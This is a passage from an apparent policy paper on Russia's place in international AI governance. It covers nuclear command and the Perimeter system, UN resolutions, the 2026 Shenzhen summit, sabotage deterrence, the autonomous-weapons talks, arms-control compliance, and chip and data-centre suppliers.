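The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. In a test in November 1984, a command rocket took off and sent a radio signal that launched an intercontinental missile from the Baikonur range. Perimeter entered service in early 1985.

Much of what is publicly known about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who worked on it, and journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him for *The Dead Hand* (2009). On their account, the leadership first has to activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then register nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and communication links to the General Staff fail, authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker, who can launch command rockets that broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

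Soviet designers considered making Perimeter fully automatic, as it is in the popular legend, where it would destroy the United States without any human involvement. Yarynich said that they rejected this version, but at least one former Soviet general told American interviewers in the early 1990s that sensors alone could trigger a launch, so the matter is not quite settled.

Perimeter probably still exists. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a newspaper in December 2011 that it was on duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who then announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to reposition. But nobody has published good evidence of how the system works today or whether it uses AI.

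Yarynich thought Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who was unsure about a warning could wait, knowing that the officers in the bunker could retaliate later. This is a reasonable argument for a system that leaves the decision to people. With a fully automatic version, leaders could wait just as safely, but a sensor fault could start a war.

Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, follows fixed rules, so it is not AI as RSIS uses the term. A ban on AI in nuclear command would therefore not cover even a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but a rule requiring human control would.

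### What the nuclear powers have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in July 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution, quotes the same phrase as a statement of French and British policy.

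The US–Chinese promise is narrower. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping came close to an agreement in 2023, but it fell apart at the last moment, according to a report in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, translated by the Russian state-run site InoSMI. In Peru on 16 November 2024, they affirmed in separate statements the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

| Use of AI | How it could cause a mistaken or hurried launch | 2022 wording (US, Britain, France) | 2024 wording (US, China) |
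|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | It reports an attack that is not happening | Requires human involvement | Does not clearly apply |
| Combining data | One flaw corrupts several sources at once | Requires human involvement | Does not clearly apply |
| Advice | Officers trust a ranking they have no time to check | Requires human involvement | Does not clearly apply |
| Launch | Nobody can stop a mistake | Requires human involvement | Requires human control |

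The 2024 promise would allow AI to produce the warning, interpret it and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision. Neither promise is legally binding.

Russia has not joined either of them and does not openly support the US–Chinese position. The South China Morning Post describes Russia as warier than China of formal limits on AI in nuclear command and unwilling to accept commitments that would restrict its armed forces. Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, so this reluctance does not mean it plans to let a machine decide. However, the doctrine does not address the use of AI in warning or advice.

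### The votes at the United Nations

Mexico proposed the 2025 resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. In the non-binding resolution, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, whether or not they include AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems would not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own.

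The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

RSIS reports that Russia called it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command. Pakistan thought the resolution too narrow because it left out risks beyond command systems. One such risk is that AI could help an enemy find missile submarines or mobile launchers, which could make a government want to launch before it loses them.

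States could vote against the resolution without opposing human control. Britain and France voted against it even though it quoted their own promise, and the United States did so even though it quoted the US joint affirmation with China. Russia may also have had other reasons, but its vote is more worrying than theirs because it has made no comparable promise elsewhere.

Russia has also opposed wider UN work on military AI. Russia and the United States were among the five states that voted against a resolution calling for talks on the subject, which the General Assembly adopted with 167 votes in favour, according to the United Nations. The talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices.

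In November 2026 Russia won a committee vote for its own AI resolution, by 79 to 57 with 42 abstentions. North Korea was among the co-sponsors. Kommersant reports that the text leaves out military uses of AI, so Russia chose to address only civilian AI when it could set the subject itself. The vote is weak evidence about nuclear command, because Western governments had many other reasons to vote against a Russian text.

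### Why human control is hard to verify

If inspectors could visit a command bunker, they might see an officer who has to approve every order. They could not easily tell whether, in a crisis, that officer would have ten minutes and the original radar data or thirty seconds and a single recommendation from a computer. The officer makes the decision in both cases but has much control only in the first. RSIS notes that governments have yet to settle how to define human control or what counts as oversight.

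Missiles and bombers are large and hard to replace, so inspectors can count them. Software isn't visible in the same way, and a government could change it the day after an inspection. To prove it had made no changes, the government would have to show inspectors the code and convince them that its forces used that version.

Governments also have a good reason to refuse inspections. An enemy that learns how a command system works may learn how to disable it, so a thorough inspection could make the inspected country fear a first strike and want to launch sooner. A violation might also leave no outward sign until a crisis, when it would be too late to respond.

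Few leaders want to give up a decision as important as launching nuclear weapons. A promise to keep that decision in human hands is therefore largely self-enforcing and may need little verification by other states, though it also changes little. Military planners gain more from automating warning and advice, however, and each step towards doing so can look harmless.

Governments can verify some related promises much more easily. In 1988, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches. Satellites can detect a launch, so each side can check whether the other gave notice. Advance notice also makes false alarms less likely, whether people or AI interpret the data. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the South China Morning Post that launch notification would be the easiest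 result to achieve in serious talks between the United States, Russia and China. China had drawn criticism in July 2026 for testing a submarine-launched missile without notifying other countries.

### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. It was the first such three-way summit, and Trump wanted it to be about denuclearisation. No treaty had limited the American and Russian arsenals since New START expired that February.

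A week earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that negotiators had been trying for several weeks to agree on an agenda. According to its anonymous sources, they had largely dropped the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons and were concentrating on subjects they might agree on, particularly AI in nuclear command. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relays that China wanted Washington to deal with Moscow about Ukraine and with Pyongyang about Korea. One source called AI in nuclear command a safe subject on which the three could easily agree, because it fitted their existing policies. It did fit American and Chinese policy, but it fitted Russian policy much less well.

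Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but China opposed putting it on the agenda, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026). China argues that the United States and Russia should first make deep cuts to their much larger arsenals. It reportedly offered to discuss nuclear transparency instead.

The leaders issued a declaration with four points, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full:

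- As permanent members of the UN Security Council, the three countries committed themselves to reforming the United Nations.
- They plan to increase the supply of refined petroleum products.
- They said that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction, and they stressed the immunity of state officials. The court has had a warrant out for Putin's arrest since 2023.
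- They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The declaration does not mention AI. It also gives no date for the dialogue, does not include launch notification, and contains no commitment to limit or reduce nuclear weapons. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on the declaration's sentence about nuclear war 41 years earlier. The five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022, less than two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

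Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association in Washington welcomed the line on nuclear war but called for "action on disarmament diplomacy". Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London thought Putin had gained most, because the meeting gave him credibility and an escape from isolation.

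The leaders did talk about AI. At a press conference afterwards, Putin said that all three had broadly agreed that some uses of AI needed attention so that they would not threaten security. As quoted by RT, a Russian state outlet, he did not specify which uses he meant or whether they included nuclear command. According to a transcript in the newspaper Zavtra, Putin had not named AI when a reporter first asked what the leaders had discussed, but he did say that an unplanned, open discussion had followed the prepared speeches. If AI came up only in that discussion, that would help explain why it is not in the declaration.

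Trump described a more definite agreement, but only with Xi. According to Reuters, he said the two had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing. The next day, Bessent also described the understanding on human involvement in military decisions as one between Trump and Xi, and neither he nor Trump is on record as including Putin.

Russia took part as a nuclear power and a permanent member of the Security Council, while the AI guardrails remained a matter for the United States and China. This is a setback for Sun Chenghao's idea of extending the 2024 US–Chinese statement on human control to other nuclear powers. The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers met in person and could have adopted the same statement.

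It is unclear why they didn't. Russian reluctance seems the most likely reason, since the other two governments had already accepted the sentence. But the Trump administration also dislikes international texts on AI, and the newspaper's sources may have exaggerated how much attention the subject received. The summit is therefore only weak evidence that Russia would refuse to promise human control if asked.

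The dialogue on nuclear risks could provide better evidence. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials from the three countries would stay in contact, but nobody has announced a meeting. In 2025, Russia objected that the nuclear-armed states should discuss AI among themselves before the General Assembly did. The new dialogue would let three of the nine do that, including the two with by far the largest arsenals. If Russia keeps AI off the agenda there as well, its objection at the UN will look like an excuse.

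## What Russia could do outside an agreement and what it does inside negotiations

Russia has few chips and made no public promise about AI at the Shenzhen summit, so the United States and China could reasonably decide to settle AI questions between themselves. But if they left Russia out, it could sabotage AI projects, shelter people and chips, help other outlier states or organise a rival bloc. If they let it in, it could obstruct the negotiations, or sign the agreement and then cheat.

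### Sabotage and mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that powerful states will threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects, and that this threat will stop them from racing. This theory is called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. A state that expected a rival to build it first would fear for its own survival, so it would attack the rival's data centres or power supply while it still could.

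Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the theory into three claims. The essay treats the United States as the leader and China as the attacker, and gives a rough probability for each claim:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 percent).
2. In that case, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
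3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

All three have to hold, so Delaney gives the theory roughly a one in four chance of describing what will happen (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25). The possible attacks include hacking, hiring local criminals to cut cables, missile strikes, and a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would destroy electronics across the country. Delaney considers the milder ones far more likely.

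Delaney also says that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. China can hope to prevent the large American lead it fears by staying close behind the United States, but Russia can't count on doing so. Russia also has less to lose from an exchange of sabotage, because it has too little AI hardware for the United States to retaliate in kind. The United States would have to threaten something else, such as Russia's power grid or oil exports.

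Russia has shown that it can carry out the milder attacks. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged GRU officers over this attack and over NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and caused around $10 billion in damage worldwide. In July 2024, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at courier depots in Europe. Western officials blamed the GRU, which they said had recruited people online to send the parcels. Russia denies involvement in all of these cases.

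But these attacks came nowhere near stopping an industry for six months. In 2015, Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours by operating switches manually. To stop the American AI industry for that long, an attacker would have to disable many data centres run by different companies and keep them disabled.

Delaney collects other objections to the theory, and some apply differently to Russia than to China. One is that even a superintelligence might not be able to disable every nuclear missile, in which case a nuclear power would not be defenseless against it. Russia has about seven times as many warheads as China, so it has more reason to feel safe without sabotage.

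Fear of retaliation should also restrain an attacker. It is a strong reason to doubt that a state would bomb American data centres, since nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, but it gives little reason to rule out hacking, which governments already do to each other without going to war.

Critics also point out that a country can add computing power a little at a time, so its rivals may never see an obvious moment to attack. Defenders of the theory reply that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably send more aircraft if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

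The leading country could also move its training underground or spread it over many sites. This would take time, and China might catch up in the meantime, so China could gain even from attacks that only forced the United States to protect its training. Russia is too far behind to gain much from such a delay.

Russia's weakness in AI also makes it harder for Washington to back down. China could stop its attacks and limit its own AI in exchange for American limits, which both sides could present as a fair bargain, but Russia has almost no frontier AI to limit. Russia's stronger motive may therefore not make the theory more likely to hold. Suppose the chance of a damaging attack is 80 percent for Russia rather than 60, but the chance that Washington then backs down is only 40 percent. The result is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.22, slightly less than for China.

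An agreement between the United States and China would also change Russia's motive to attack them. Russia would have less reason to attack either country if both stopped short of superintelligence and could prove it, but more reason if they mainly agreed to keep other countries from catching up.

Small, deniable attacks therefore seem much more likely than a campaign that halts American AI, but they could still damage an agreement. If a large training run failed and investigators couldn't identify the attacker, Washington might well suspect China. The US-China incident channel could help if the two governments agree beforehand when to use it.

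### Shelter, help for other states and rival blocs

Russia gave asylum in 2013 and citizenship in 2022 to Edward Snowden, who had copied secret files while working as a contractor for the US National Security Agency. A researcher who fled to Russia with a frontier model could do more damage to an agreement. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Researchers who only wanted to escape limits on their work would probably choose a country with more chips.

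Chips are much harder to hide than a model. The H100s for a three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP would fill about 4,000 servers, over three times as many as Shreya Life Sciences exported to Russia in 2024. Those servers would weigh more than 400 tonnes. A company that wanted to evade an agreement could find electricity in Russia and would face no foreign inspectors, but it would first have to get the servers past the parties' export controls.

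Russia could also help other outlier states, as it did when it vetoed the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. It has few advanced chips to give away, but it could share a stolen model or the drone software it has tested in Ukraine.

A rival bloc would most likely grow out of BRICS, a group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa that now also includes Iran, Egypt and several others. In December 2024, Putin announced an alliance of AI associations from BRICS and other countries. In a statement issued in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the group's leaders called for AI governance centred on the United Nations. This suits Russia, which has more influence at the UN than in the US–China dialogue.

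Russian officials criticize the United States and praise China, the dialogue's other member. In Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov accuses Washington of seeking technological dominance and complains that "a narrow circle of states and corporations" is gaining control of technology. China belongs to that circle too, but in September 2026 Putin welcomed Xi's proposal for countries to work together on developing AI and preventing its risks, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026).

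Resentment of the two leading AI powers could bring Russia some votes at the UN, but China has most of the AI strength in BRICS. A bloc without China would have little to offer its members, and China is unlikely to lead a bloc against an agreement it has signed. The members also disagree on military AI. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Brazil has pushed for a binding treaty, India prefers guidelines, and China and Iran have said they are open to new rules that Russia opposes.

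### Russia in the talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons are the best recent evidence of how Russia behaves in AI negotiations. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. According to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026), the parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and created an expert group on them in 2016.

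Russia has been in a small minority in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and Russia voted against it. A year later the vote was 166 to 3, with only Belarus and North Korea joining Russia. The United States supported both resolutions but opposed a later one in 2025. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, published by Stop Killer Robots, reports 163 states in favour in another vote. These resolutions are not binding, so Russia could lose the votes without having to change anything.

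The expert group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Most countries supported its draft text, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, according to diplomats cited in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The American position had hardened over the previous six months, and the United States now wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty. Russia, India and Turkey agreed.

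The United States and Russia removed several safeguards from the text on the last day, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). The deleted passages required autonomous weapons to work predictably and reliably, required states to consider ethics, and called for a person to review targets chosen by AI before an attack. The two countries made the changes in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and outside observers gone. Each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of most other delegations, and the smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

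Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, defended the deletions, telling Lenta.ru that Russia and the United States were removing value judgements and bringing the text into line with existing humanitarian law. He asked how anyone could turn respect for human dignity into specific treaty provisions. He has a point about ethics, which governments understand in different ways. But a rule that a person must review each target is specific, so his argument does not explain why the two countries removed it.

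The convention's parties met again in Geneva from 16 November for a conference that could have started treaty negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute was over whether observers, including the European Union, could speak. Løvold had predicted the day before, in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), that Russia would object to the long-standing practice of letting observers speak.

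*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies confirm the outcome. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year. By Thursday evening, all the important parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording.

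Treaty supporters spent Friday night offering concessions. They replaced "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they offered to negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions, without saying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3.30. Under the final text, states would only "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. Diplomats sometimes use such claims as a tactic, since nobody in the room can check them or persuade the officials back home.

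ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that others might take a more pessimistic view.

Other states were obstacles too. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, and that the United States proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. But diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans had looked for a compromise, while Russia was deliberately wasting time. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate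 AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) also singles out Russia.

So Russia probably weakened the text, but its absence would not have produced a binding treaty that week. Its veto also makes other countries' positions harder to judge. China could say it would accept a protocol with little risk of being bound by one, because Russia was almost certain to block it.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as others did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both groups produced strong treaties quickly, but Russia, the United States and China joined neither. Russia's absence badly damaged the landmine treaty. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all withdrew from it, citing the military threat from Russia. In Barrett's terms, Russia had made leaving the treaty better for its neighbours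 than staying. A treaty on autonomous weapons that left Russia free to use them would probably face the same pressure.

### Putin's warning and Russia's own weapons

On 1 October 2026, between the two Geneva meetings, Putin told the Valdai Club, an annual forum in Russia, that the limits on using AI in security were "a question of humanity's survival" (quoted in Russian by the state-funded site Life.ru, 2026). He called for an honest, professional international discussion of the subject and wanted to preserve humanitarian limits in war as weapons became more destructive.

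The state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) quotes him as saying that AI had already made decisions in both civilian and military settings according to its own idea of what was useful. He expected algorithms to take on more and more responsibility. He attributed this to technical progress, which he said nobody could stop, and did not propose a rule against it.

Russia accepts much less when the limits would apply to its own forces. In papers for the Geneva talks, it has argued that existing humanitarian law is enough, that each state should decide how people control its autonomous weapons, and that this control need not be direct. Under such a rule, the V2U drone could be legal even if it picks its own targets, as long as Russia considers its form of control adequate. Russian diplomats helped delete the requirement for human review of targets less than four weeks before Putin's speech,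 and they refused to negotiate seven weeks after it.

In a statement on 12 October, Alimov accused Washington of abandoning the principle of human control over significant decisions because it had renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence". But a month earlier, Russia had worked with the United States to remove a form of human control from the Geneva text.

Russia's actions suggest that it prefers discussions that leave its forces unrestricted. Putin may sincerely worry about AI weapons and still refuse to limit his own during a war, but this explains Russia's actions less well. Ukraine is fighting the same war, and the Guardian lists it among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. The words Russia's diplomats delete in negotiations are therefore better evidence of what it would accept than Putin's speeches, which don't bind the diplomats.

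### Russia's arms control record

Sceptics can point to several treaties that Moscow signed and broke. The worst case is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union helped to launch it, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors to look for the programme.

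Russia's record on chemical weapons is mixed. It declared almost 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention and had destroyed them all by September 2017, with international inspectors watching. Six months later, someone used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Britain charged Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denies responsibility, but it probably destroyed its declared stockpile and kept a small secret capability, which inspectors had much less chance of finding.

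The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled.

Some years later Russia developed a new missile, the 9M729, which the United States said violated the treaty. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was not meant for use on land. According to American intelligence, Russia disguised the violation by testing the 9M729 this way at well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher at less than 500. Each test looked permissible, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia said that the missile could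 fly only 480 kilometres. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build such missiles.

New START, the last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, worked well for most of its term. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and let each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries conducted 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their forces. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, though he promised to respect the limits until the treaty expired.

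| Treaty | Outside checks | Russian or Soviet conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Ran a vast secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspections, mainly of declared sites | Destroyed the declared stockpile; probably kept a small secret capability |
| INF Treaty | Inspections until 2001 | Destroyed 1,846 missiles; later deployed a banned one, according to the United States |
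| New START | Inspections until 2020 | Kept to the limits under inspection; later suspended participation |

Russia has kept its promises best where inspectors could count large objects. Inspections may not be the only reason, because in the 1990s Russia also had much better relations with the United States and was too poor to maintain its old arsenal. But good relations can't fully explain it, because inspections under New START continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

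Russia also has grounds for distrust. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972. The withdrawal was legal, but it taught Moscow that a new American president might abandon a treaty an earlier one had signed.

This record suggests that a Russian promise to limit large AI training runs would be worth much more than a promise to keep humans in control of drones. Inspectors could count the servers in a data centre, as they once counted missiles, but drone software is as hard to inspect as the software in a command bunker.

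### Four ways to include Russia

The United States and China could admit Russia as a full member, give it a seat only on nuclear matters, consult it through China, or let it join after the two have agreed on a text.

| Form | What the parties would gain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full membership | Russian promises on every subject, perhaps with inspections | Russia could weaken or delay the text |
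| Seat on nuclear matters | A chance to cover the largest arsenal | Russia might demand concessions on other subjects |
| Consultation through China | Warning of Russian objections, without a Russian veto | China can't make promises for Russia |
| Later accession | A text that Russia has not weakened | Russia might never join |

The Geneva experience is the main reason to consider full membership risky, but much of that risk comes from the consensus rule. If members could adopt a text by majority, Russia could delay it but not block it. However, the United States and China would probably refuse to be outvoted, and Russia would be unlikely to accept a lower status than theirs in a body it joined as an equal. The parties would also gain little at present from including Russia in a limit on frontier training, since it has few of the chips that inspectors would count.

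A seat in talks on nuclear matters fits Russia's importance better, and the dialogue promised in Shenzhen could provide one. Russia might use the seat to bargain over other things. Alimov calls Western sanctions illegitimate, so Russia could ask for access to chips in return for a promise about nuclear command. The United States could refuse, because Russia would also benefit if all three governments kept humans in charge of nuclear command.

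Consulting Russia through China has some basis. The two countries' foreign ministries held talks on military AI in Beijing in early 2024, and the Russian side said afterwards that their approaches were close. Russia also has reason to listen to China, since it depends on Chinese chips and models. But in November 2026 China said it was open to a protocol on autonomous weapons, and Russia blocked one. The United States would also have to trust China, its main rival, to report accurately what Russia wanted. So consultation through China is useful for exchanging information but a poor way to obtain commitments.

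The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for letting states join an agreement later. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened it for signature in 1968, and it took effect in 1970 without China and France, which already had nuclear weapons. Both joined in 1992. The treaty survived their absence, but the parties to an AI agreement could hardly wait 24 years for an important state to join. Letting Russia join later therefore works best where the other parties can manage without it for some time. They could do so on frontier training, because Russia would probably need years to catch up even if the leaders stopped advancing.

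Whether it is worse to leave Russia out or to let it in therefore depends on the subject. For nuclear command, leaving it out is worse, because better security at American data centres would not make Russian launch procedures safer. For frontier training, a US–China agreement that Russia could join later looks better than three-way negotiations from the start. The agreement's entry into force should not depend on Russia, or Russia would have the same power over it that it had over the Kyoto Protocol. The parties would have to protect their models and data centres from Russian attacks whether or not Russia signed.

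None of the four forms works well for autonomous weapons. Russia is using them, or something close to them, in the largest war in Europe since 1945, so a treaty without Russia would leave out one of the states that matter most. But when the parties to the convention, including Russia, met for a week in Geneva, they could not agree to "negotiate".

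## Other states without leading AI firms

Russia matters to an AI agreement mainly because of its nuclear weapons and its readiness to block negotiations. Other states without leading AI firms have different kinds of leverage, depending on what they can build, wreck or withhold. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply chips or the machines and materials for making them, and the Gulf states host large data centres. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Iran has drones and hackers.

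### Suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines

Very few companies make the hardware for frontier training, so a limit on compute would depend on a few governments. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control.

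The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the most advanced chips, and it builds about 70 a year. ORF America's *Beyond ASML* notes that Nvidia and Taiwan's TSMC depend on these machines. In mid-2025, the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung made about four fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers print patterns on.

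The best-documented case of a supplier's leverage concerns ASML's older machines, which can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* describes the case, drawing on interviews with former American and Dutch officials. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' exports of chipmaking equipment to China and pressed its allies to follow. The Dutch government agreed in January 2023, in a deal that neither side published, and introduced export controls that June, but it issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent China 37 machines in October and November 2023 alone, and China's share of its sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. The Dutch revoked some of the licences after the Americans found out.

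The Netherlands could delay the restrictions but not refuse them. American law claims authority over foreign products that contain American technology, and ASML's machines contain a lot of it, including the EUV light source, which a subsidiary makes in San Diego. None of the former American officials said they had held back for fear of Dutch retaliation. They had mainly wanted to stay on good terms with allies. Dylan concludes that a supplier has real leverage only if the stronger state can't easily replace its product, would lose more than the supplier from a cut-off, and couldn't force it to give in by retaliating elsewhere, for instance in finance or defence.

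Bond University takes the opposite view, that the United States does not control the most important lever in the contest. It adds that the Netherlands has lost billions of dollars in Chinese sales on the assumption that Washington is a reliable partner, and that this assumption now looks weaker. This is a good reason to expect more Dutch resistance, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

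Suppliers can also undermine a limit by accident. In October 2024 the research company TechInsights found a TSMC-made part in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC was not allowed to supply. TSMC had apparently made the part for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied any link with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies later reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million such parts. Even if each had only a fifth of an H100's speed, together they would equal 400,000 H100s, about twelve times the number needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in three months.

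Suppliers also tend to lose leverage once they use it. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened exports to South Korea of three materials for making chips and displays, including photoresist. South Korean companies looked for other sources, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. China is likewise trying to develop its own source of EUV machines. ORF Middle East cites a December 2025 Reuters report that China had built a prototype, but that it wasn't ready for commercial use. If China joined an agreement, inspectors would have to count the output of Chinese factories as well as China's imports.

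Taiwan is the hardest supplier to include in a treaty, because China claims it as part of its territory and would not sign with it as an equal. But Taiwan can be included by other means. It lost its place in the International Atomic Energy Agency after Beijing took China's seat at the UN in 1971, but the agency has continued to inspect Taiwanese nuclear sites under an arrangement involving the United States. More recently, Taiwan endorsed the principles of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, in a separate joint statement, according to Tanner and colleagues.

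### Hosts of large data centres

The Gulf states have money, land and cheap energy, and much of the computing power they are attracting belongs to American companies. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the finished campus could power around 3.5 million Nvidia H100s. Reuters reported at the time that the Emirates might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies.

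The conditions on these sales show that the supplier has had more leverage than the host. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 promised to phase out Chinese hardware. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department cleared G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. If each chip is counted as 2.5 H100s, the full allotment would let either company complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 33 days.

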